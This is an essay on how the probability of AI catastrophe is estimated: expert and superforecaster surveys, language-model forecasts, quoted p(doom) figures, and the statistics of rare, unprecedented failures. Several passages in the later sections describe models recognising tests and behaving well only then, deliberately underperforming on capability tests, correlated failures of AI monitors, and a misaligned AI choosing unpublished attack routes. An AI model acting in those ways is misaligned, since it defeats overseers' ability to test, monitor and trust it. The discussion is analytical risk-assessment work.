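Researchers can ask directly how likely a catastrophe is, instead of working through the steps of a scenario. They have asked AI specialists, people with a record of good forecasts and, in 2026, language models. The answers for the years up to 2030 range from below 1% to over 20%, partly because they refer to different events.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

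The highest survey figures come from a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counts as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 specialists from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, 34 to 163 of them divided 100 points among five levels of harm. Between rounds, they saw the others' answers without names and could change their own.

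The experts divided their points twice for each risk, once under each of two scenarios covering the period up to September 2030. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce these risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the 24 risks.

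| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 17% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigation, the largest estimates fell by roughly half, but five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality, and none fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations briefly to avoid suggesting a number to the experts. They acknowledge that different experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

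Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one of the 18 risks would lead to catastrophe by 2030. They warn readers not to infer it from the separate estimates, because the risks are probably correlated. For example, with a 10% chance for each risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they always occurred together.

### A panel with a higher bar

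The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, asks about much larger disasters. Its *Introducing LEAP* presents the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have predicted events unusually well.

The panel's ninth survey ran in May and June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it counted a disaster as a catastrophe only if more than one in ten people alive at the start of a five-year period died by the end of it. At today's population, that is over 800 million people. The institute also asked how likely an AI-related catastrophe would be if progress were slow, with AI remaining a capable assistant to human workers, or rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The first row below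 comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

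The same survey included a question about a far less severe outcome, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. The experts gave the more severe disaster a 2% chance over the same period.

The institute had also used the 10% threshold in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 from this tournament and a later study, as well as a tournament estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century. Extinction is an even narrower event, since a disaster that kills a billion people would leave more than seven billion alive.

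### Why the figures differ by a factor of seventy

The MIT study's highest figure for 2030 is 21.5%, about seventy times the panel's 0.3%. The disagreement looks even larger given that the panel was estimating the risk from AI as a whole, while the 21.5% is for one risk out of 24.

Much of the gap could come from differing definitions. On MIT's scale, an event can be catastrophic without killing anyone if it costs $100 billion or causes a global collapse of democracy. The experts gave AI-generated false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and most of them probably weren't picturing a million deaths.

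The panel's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion allows a rough comparison with MIT's scale, which has the same financial threshold. The panel's experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031. The institute's wording doesn't make clear whether this figure assumes that an event will happen at some point. If it does, the experts' overall chance is about 16% (0.25 × 0.62). Either way, people who consider a catastrophe on the 10% scale very unlikely by 2030 gave a double-digit probability to a smaller one by about the same date. They would presumably have given a lower probability for a million deaths or $100 billion, since 50 deaths is a much lower threshold.

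News reports can leave out the definition of the top level. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) sums up the highest figures as a 20% chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". But an expert could have given the top level 20 points because of financial losses, without predicting deaths on that scale.

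The choice of experts probably matters too. Saeri and colleagues tracked 826 invitations, which produced 163 participants. The rest of the panel came through other channels, including a public self-nomination form, which people who worry about AI have more reason to fill in. The experts also rated only their own fields, which may be the ones that worry them most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and cite research showing that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. On the institute's low-bar question, however, the superforecasters gave the higher figure.

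Saeri and colleagues' figures may also be higher because they report means, while the institute reports medians. If 80 of 100 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.5% and the other 20 put it at 60%, the median is 0.5% and the mean is 12.4%. The MIT experts disagreed sharply about how many points to give the top level, so their medians may be much lower than their means. The researchers have published the data, so anyone can check this.

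Dividing points among five levels may also have raised the answers. Someone with no idea might give each level 20 points, which is close to the highest average in the study. The experts clearly weren't all doing this, because they rated some risks much lower than others. Still, 5 points can seem small when dividing points among levels, while someone asked for a single percentage can easily answer 0.1%.

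Finally, "business as usual" assumes that nobody adds new safeguards, while the panel's 0.3% is not conditional on that. With mitigations, the top MIT figures fall to 12%, still forty times the panel's. Differences in definitions probably explain the largest part of the remaining gap, but nobody can tell exactly how much until someone asks both groups the same question.

### Epidemics, conditions and safeguards

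A single probability doesn't help a government decide what to do. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 skilled generalist forecasters, how various conditions would change their estimates of the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median estimates.

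| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from tricking models into giving dangerous help, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these would remove nearly 90% of the increase. This estimate is useful to a legislator even if every figure in the table is three times too high, as long as the errors are similar in each row.

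Some of the experts' answers are hard to reconcile. A world in which half of all novices can make a live influenza virus sounds more dangerous than one in which AI does well on a test, yet the experts gave a lower probability of catastrophe in the first.

A bigger problem emerged when a condition came true. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Experts who stood by their conditional answers should then have raised their estimates from about 0.3% towards 1.5%. Later that year the institute began a new survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe it in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The groups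 were different and the new definition was slightly wider, so the comparison is loose, but it shows no sign of a fivefold rise.

The 77 forecasters also predicted the result of an experiment. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025, some without their biological safeguards.

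| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. However, the groups of forecasters were small. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the probability of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

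In biology, forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a test and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. A reader who knew about only one of these errors could wrongly adjust every forecast of biological risk in the same direction. The trial tested models that are now more than a year old, so its results don't establish how much today's models help.

### Forecasts by language models

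In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard that replaces the panel with four language models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5). Each model estimates the chance that AI will be the immediate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the population. On 10 September the dashboard's median estimate was 0.01% for the following 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

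These figures imply a steep rise in risk. The models' average for late 2027 to 2030 is about 0.14% a year, 14 times their figure for the first 12 months. Multiplying the first year's figure by the number of years would therefore understate the risk over a longer period.

The models' estimates are fairly close to the human experts' for 2030 but three times as high for 2050. For 2050, they range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), a column published the following month, gives the models' figure for 2050 as below 5%. The dashboard updates regularly, so any figure quoted from it needs a date.

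The main reason to take the models' forecasts seriously is that one model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting benchmark in July 2026. Models also don't tire, so the institute can ask them about many outcomes and dates, and about how their answers would change if AI improved faster than expected. When each model assumed a capability level for March 2027 that it gave a 25% chance of being exceeded, the estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

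That last figure deserves more caution than the others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Models had improved since then, but researchers had not yet measured by how much.

The panel of four models is also narrow. Two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, companies that also build the systems whose risks the models are estimating. All four were probably trained on many of the same texts, including earlier human forecasts, so any agreement with the experts may partly reflect those forecasts.

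### Hubinger's 10% and Amodei's 25%

Newspapers are more likely to quote one person's estimate than a panel's. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quoted his estimate, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that existing models posed a low risk and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

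This statement is clearer than most of its kind, though much of its precision was lost in the retelling. It specifies an outcome, a period and a minimum probability, and "all humans" rules out the weaker reading that The Straits Times' caption left open.

Maxwell (2026) reported Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" as "10%" in the headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. The article's summary also added "without proper safeguards", which makes the estimate conditional. Hubinger attached no such condition, so his figure should already allow for the chance that safeguards work.

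The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attributes the estimate to "researchers" and changes the period to "this decade", although the article itself gives the right period. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10% chance by 2031, a little over four years away, would amount to about 22% over ten years, more than double the original estimate.

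The Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* merges Hubinger's two remarks into a single quotation that gives a more than 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone. Read literally, that is the chance that AI will be able to kill everyone, not that it will do so. Hubinger's own "it" is slightly ambiguous, but most readers will have taken him to mean the chance that AI will actually kill everyone.

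The meaning of a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has changed even more. Axios reported it in September 2025 as his "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability of an AI disaster. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains that some people use this term for extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. It gives Amodei's estimate as a 10% to 25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome". Two days later, the Forecasting Research Institute described it as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades and contrasted it with the panel's 0.3% and 2%. If Amodei meant doom in the broader sense, part of that difference comes from how the outcome was defined.

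Neither figure is an Anthropic estimate. Hubinger used the word "personally", and the Financial Express notes that the company has not assigned a 10% probability to extinction. Both figures concern future AI from any developer over a decade or more, while Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment concerns models it has already built. The two views are compatible, and Amodei apparently holds both, since the chief executive normally approves the Risk Reports.

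Estimates from well-known people vary widely. Scribner lists about 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

### What a good record proves

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made superforecasters famous, tests predictions by defining the event precisely, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford points out that this doesn't work well for human extinction, since no one would be left to check the forecast. We also learn very little from scoring forecasts of smaller catastrophes.

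Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, her error adds (*p* − *q*)² to her score on average. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01. Saying 0.1% when the true chance is 1% adds about 0.00008, less than a hundredth as much, even though her forecast is too low by a factor of ten.

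Waiting for outcomes is a slow way to tell which forecaster is more accurate about rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a long list of unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each 0.1%, and none happens. The list would need about 330 disasters for the record to favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1. If humanity survives the next ten years, that will favour a 0.1% forecast of extinction in that period over a 10% forecast by only 1.11 to 1.

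The best available evidence about accuracy comes from the 2022 tournament, where 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, which were to predict that nothing would change and to predict that current trends would continue. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and it would also do well on questions about catastrophes until one occurred.

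Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI systems a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts had given them 8.6%. AI systems reached it that month. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't cautious about all technology. If the 2026 panel is also underestimating AI progress, its conditional answers suggest that its estimate for 2030 should be closer to 1% than to 0.3%.

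The institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the resolved short-term questions and how worried they were about long-term risks. More questions resolve in 2030, but for now a good record on elections or test scores is weak evidence that a forecaster's probability of extinction is accurate.

Researchers sometimes reward forecasters for predicting other people's answers when a question can't be scored in time. Forecasters who do this well also tend to do well on short-term questions, but nobody knows whether that extends to distant ones. The method gives forecasters a reason to stay close to the consensus. It can also confuse readers. The institute revised its account of an early LEAP survey because one question had asked panelists to predict the panel's later judgement rather than the probability of the event.

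Large panels look reassuring, but experts who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues make many of the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* experts have an average correlation of *r*, their mean is only as reliable as that of this many independent experts:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the errors of 163 experts have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, their average is about as informative as the average of five independent estimates. The MIT study gives a 95% range of 16.9% to 26.4% for its highest figure. This range shows how much the mean might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but it doesn't account for any error they all share.

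Showing experts one another's answers can make this worse. The researchers in the MIT study also pre-filled each person's earlier answers, so keeping them took no effort. Anonymity at least removes the pressure to agree with someone senior, and people who have misread a definition can discover their mistake by reading the others' reasons. Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of an outbreak moved much closer together after the laboratory trial. The forecasters had learned both the trial's result and each other's estimates, so some of that agreement may reflect new evidence and some may be imitation.

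Forecasts of smaller harms offer a better chance of catching experts' mistakes early. The LEAP experts expect losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow, or $31 billion if it is rapid. Researchers can check these forecasts against the FBI's next annual figures. An expert who is wrong about cybercrime could still be right about extinction, but she would have to explain why her extinction forecast should be trusted.

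## Why probabilities of unprecedented events are hard to establish

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so every estimate of their probability rests on indirect evidence. A developer can point to tests that went well, years in which nothing terrible happened, or an argument for why a disaster should be rare. Such evidence may support a claim that the probability is less than 1 in 1,000, but it can rarely support a claim of less than 1 in a million, for reasons surgeons and software engineers worked out long before language models existed.

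### What a clean record shows

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent tests of a model, and the model never does anything dangerous. If the chance of failure in each test is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for *p* is the value at which a clean record would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a death cannot rule out a death rate of 3%.

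To support a claim that a model's failure rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million representative trials without a failure. Even that may not be reassuring, because this limit is per use. If people use the model ten million times a day, three million clean tests are compatible with ten failures a day.

For a catastrophe that affects a whole society, a year is the natural unit to count as one trial. Four years without such a catastrophe are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of up to 53% a year. Hardly anyone believes the risk has been that high, but their reasons must rest on evidence other than the record. Humanity would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to support a claim of 1 in 10,000 a year from the record alone.

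### Littlewood and Strigini on software

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours raised the same problem for aircraft computers. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that a complex program meets it. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief and updates it as evidence comes in. If she starts with no view about the failure rate, and the program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

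*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Testers would have to run it without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to establish an even chance of it lasting another billion.

An observer who is confident before testing can still be confident afterward, but the testing will have added very little to that confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. To reach that conclusion, she essentially has to believe it before she begins testing.

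Repairing faults tends to improve reliability less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system in which testers repaired the program after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and becoming confident in the repair requires running the program for a long time again.

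A company might instead estimate the risk from its track record. If all *n* products of a method have succeeded, an observer who started with no view should expect the next one to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After twenty harmless models, there is therefore a 1/22, or about 4.5%, chance that the next one is harmful. The calculation also assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are.

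Littlewood and Strigini looked at several other kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of a program, which may not match the program's real surroundings. Separate teams can write two versions of a program so that one catches the other's mistakes, but both versions are likely to fail on the same difficult inputs. (AI developers who use one model to monitor another are likely to face the same problem.) Together, this evidence supports a stronger claim than testing alone, but one not nearly strong enough for the most demanding requirements.

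### Models that change and models that notice

AI developers have more difficulty establishing that serious failures are unlikely than makers of aircraft software do, because they replace their models every few months and a long record without failures is evidence about the old model. If there is a 1% chance that retraining has introduced a serious new fault, experience with the previous version cannot reduce the probability of a serious fault in the new one below 1%, no matter how long that experience is.

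Tests also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that testers cannot yet use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. With AI, attackers deliberately create some of this mismatch by searching for the rare inputs on which safeguards fail. A filter that fails on one random request in a million may fail every time for a criminal who has found the right request.

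Test results are hardest to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well whenever it does, three million tests without misbehaviour provide only as much evidence as 300,000, and the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit on how often it misbehaves elsewhere. The developer doesn't know how many tests the model recognises, and can't find out from the test results alone.

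Collman, Rogero and Brewer add in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that if capable models deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, the tests will be least reliable just after a large jump in ability, when a developer most needs them. Their essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, but the views are their own.

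These doubts remain even with faster computers. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that engineers could by then simulate far more testing than in 1993, but that the main uncertainty had moved to the testing equipment and to whether it could correctly recognise a failure. Similarly, an AI developer can run millions of automated tests quite cheaply but must still trust the program that grades the answers.

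The two researchers also correct readers who think they proposed a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, below which nobody can justify a probability. The lowest probability that can be justified depends on the system and the evidence, and it can be much lower for a simple shutdown device with a few lines of code than for a sprawling network.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Developers usually reach very low probabilities by argument, since they could never run enough tests. The argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways, and their probabilities add up:

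P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe (X) given that the report's argument is sound (A).

Say a developer's argument puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a million. Reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does:

(10⁻⁶ × 0.99) + (10⁻² × 0.01) ≈ 10⁻⁴

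The total is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the published figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer refined the argument until its estimate fell to 1 in a billion, the total would hardly change, but halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve it.

Serious mistakes are common enough to matter. According to Ord and colleagues, one analysis estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals. Only the worst errors lead to retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors.

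Ord and colleagues distinguish between mistakes in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation mistake, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. American physicists expected a 1954 nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the reactions of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, since nobody then knew that radioactivity heats the planet from within. Researchers have no theory of how training shapes an AI system's goals that is nearly as good as the physics of 1954, so a safety argument about AI is presumably more likely to be flawed than one about a bomb.

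The main test case is particle physics. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists estimated the chance that it would create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. The physicists' argument needed around 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the estimated chance of disaster.

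The physicists' reasoning was flawed. They had relied on the Earth, Moon and stars having survived countless natural collisions. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Two other researchers noticed the flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument does not have to mean a higher risk.

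*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a risk below 10⁻⁴⁰ from the Large Hadron Collider. To justify that much confidence, a person would have to be wrong less than once in 10⁴⁰ comparable arguments, so the figure is useless as an estimate of the risk even if it follows correctly from the physics.

The weak point in the correction is P(X | not A). In the developer's example, changing this from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 brings the total back down to about 1.1 in a million. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what value to use for a collider. A flaw in an argument that a model cannot escape control is more worrying than a flaw in a collider's safety report, which is no positive reason to expect the end of the world, because the developer has built the model to pursue goals and find ways round obstacles.

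Extra uncertainty tends to raise a very low risk estimate, because an estimate of one in a million can fall by at most one in a million but can rise by far more. Some readers object that the uncertainty could just as well lower the risk, which is true of a moderate estimate. Others worry that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

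A second argument can greatly reduce the correction if it fails independently of the first. If each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000, and the developer's total drops to about 2 in a million. If the second has a 10% chance of failing whenever the first does, the total is about 11 in a million. Ord and colleagues also suggest that one team argue for safety while another tries to demonstrate a danger. Anthropic made a similar correction, in words rather than numbers, when it raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August 2026.

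### The Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors

The Space Shuttle is one of two technologies that have had enough accidents to test old estimates of their risk. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 *Challenger* explosion. He reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one.

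NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68. If the true chance of losing a Shuttle was 1 in 100 per mission, the probability of at least two losses was 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the probability was about one in a million.

The shuttle's record before the accident could not have settled which risk estimate was right. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th mission, and at a risk of 1 in 100 there was a 79% chance that the first 24 would all succeed, so those successes gave little support to management's lower figure. As *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out, the engineers had no large set of trials either. They did have a good understanding of particular weaknesses, such as rubber seals that stiffened in the cold. One famous failure doesn't prove that low estimates are usually wrong, because no commission investigates the estimates that hold up.

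Nuclear power has a longer record, and its risk estimates have been less far off. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated a reactor's chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per year. By the end of 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, so the study's rate implied 0.75 meltdowns. The actual number depends on how one counts them.

| What counts | Events | Approximate reactor-years | Observed rate per year |
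|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents with a major meltdown: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Reactors that melted, including three at Fukushima | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| American commercial reactors only | 1 | 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

On the first count, the observed rate was four times the prediction, and the chance of so many accidents at the predicted rate was about 4%. Critics of nuclear power can raise the count further by including partial meltdowns in early and experimental reactors. Defenders reply that the study examined two American reactors, so Chernobyl, a Soviet design, is not evidence about its accuracy, and that one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. For American reactors alone, the predicted rate gave an 18% chance of at least one meltdown, so Three Mile Island is only weak evidence against that rate.

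The reactor analysts' prediction was probably too low by a factor of about four to seven, based on worldwide counts, whereas the Shuttle managers' was too low by a factor of more than a thousand. Even with three accidents to study, experts disagree about whether the reactor prediction was wrong. The reactor analysts had detailed fault trees, parts with known failure rates and a technology that changed slowly, none of which AI developers have yet.

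### Disasters that dominate the average

Even where accidents are common enough to count, past losses can be a poor guide to future ones. Suppose accidents with at least 10 deaths happen once a year, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes them ten times rarer. Accidents with at least 100 deaths then happen once a decade, and those with at least 1,000 once a century.

Each tenfold range of death tolls adds about 23 expected deaths a year, whether it runs from 10 to 100 deaths or from 100 million to a billion. The total for all accidents, up to one that kills the entire world population, is roughly 200 a year. But the worst accident in 50 years of records will typically have killed several hundred people, and accidents with up to 500 deaths account for only about 39 of the 200. An analyst who averages the record will therefore miss around four-fifths of the expected deaths.

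Losses are heavy-tailed when rare, very large events can account for much of the total. How much the largest AI disasters add to expected deaths depends on how fast frequency falls with size among disasters that nobody has seen. This can be illustrated by grouping accidents into ranges by death toll, each ten times higher than the last. If accidents became twenty times rarer from one range to the next, each range would add half as many expected deaths as the one below it, and ordinary accidents would dominate. If they became only five times rarer, each range would add twice as many, and the top range would contribute about half of all expected deaths. Records can give a rough idea of how fast frequency falls for accidents with up to a few hundred deaths, but they can't show that the rate stays the same up to a billion.

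### Disasters nobody has imagined

Analysts can only assign probabilities to events they have thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine for thinking of more events. The routine is modelled on the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a given day. No such attack has happened, but the details let insurers work out which buildings and workers would be affected.

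For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who price risk for insurers, would then estimate its probability and the losses. They would also update their figures for disasters that really happen. The agency would combine the estimates, publish the story with the revised total, and start again with a new story. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses a model to help make a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway to it.

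Carpenter and colleagues sort disasters into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Each round of stories is supposed to move a disaster from the last group to the middle one. In their model, disasters of a given type occur at random, at an average of λ per year, and cause an average loss of ξ each, so the expected annual loss is λξ. With data, an analyst estimates λ by dividing the number of events by the number of years, and ξ by averaging the losses. For a disaster that has never happened, this method gives a rate of zero and leaves the average loss undefined, so the underwriters have to supply both figures.

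The model also gives the error of an analyst who relies on history and casually thinks of only a share π of the imagined disasters:

(π − 1) × λξ

If unprecedented disasters have a combined rate of 1 in 1,000 a year and kill 10,000 people on average, they add 10 expected deaths a year. An analyst who thinks only of disasters that account for 30% of those deaths will underestimate the total by 7 deaths a year.

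This proves less than it seems to, because the formula measures her error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the truth. If the underwriters greatly exaggerate each danger, she could get closer to the truth by ignoring some dangers. Carpenter and colleagues discuss this problem, and their main safeguard is to keep the writers separate from the underwriters, who can assign a vivid story a very low probability.

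Heavy tails are also a problem for the model, because it assumes a finite average loss and a finite moment-generating function, which heavy-tailed distributions generally lack. Both assumptions technically hold for deaths, which can't exceed the world's population, but an average based on a few imagined disasters can still change enormously when someone adds a worse one.

Carpenter and colleagues list other limits. Disasters may come in clusters, as when attackers discover a new weakness, but the model treats them as independent. Writers may keep producing stories that resemble earlier ones. A misaligned AI could read the published stories and choose something that isn't in them, so the agency may need to keep some of the stories secret.

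Collman and colleagues argue that covering 99% of the ways to attack a company removes less than 99% of the risk, because a capable attacker will look for the remaining 1%. They also object to Meta's framework, which considers a catastrophe only if the company can identify a causal pathway to it. When a technology is new, failing to find a pathway is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Should anyone publish a number?

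Some engineers conclude that such probabilities do more harm than good. Littlewood and Strigini report that practitioners they respect consider it infeasible to put a probability on design faults, and regard the demand for one as a waste of resources and a "dangerous temptation for self-delusion". These practitioners would prefer better engineering practice without a probability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that gives no guidance on certain prediction methods because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

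Carpenter and colleagues write that probabilistic reasoning "loses much of its meaning" when nobody can list the possible outcomes, although they then propose a way to do it. A precise figure can also mislead more than a verbal description. NASA management's estimate that the Shuttle had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure made the programme sound safer than "very safe" would have.

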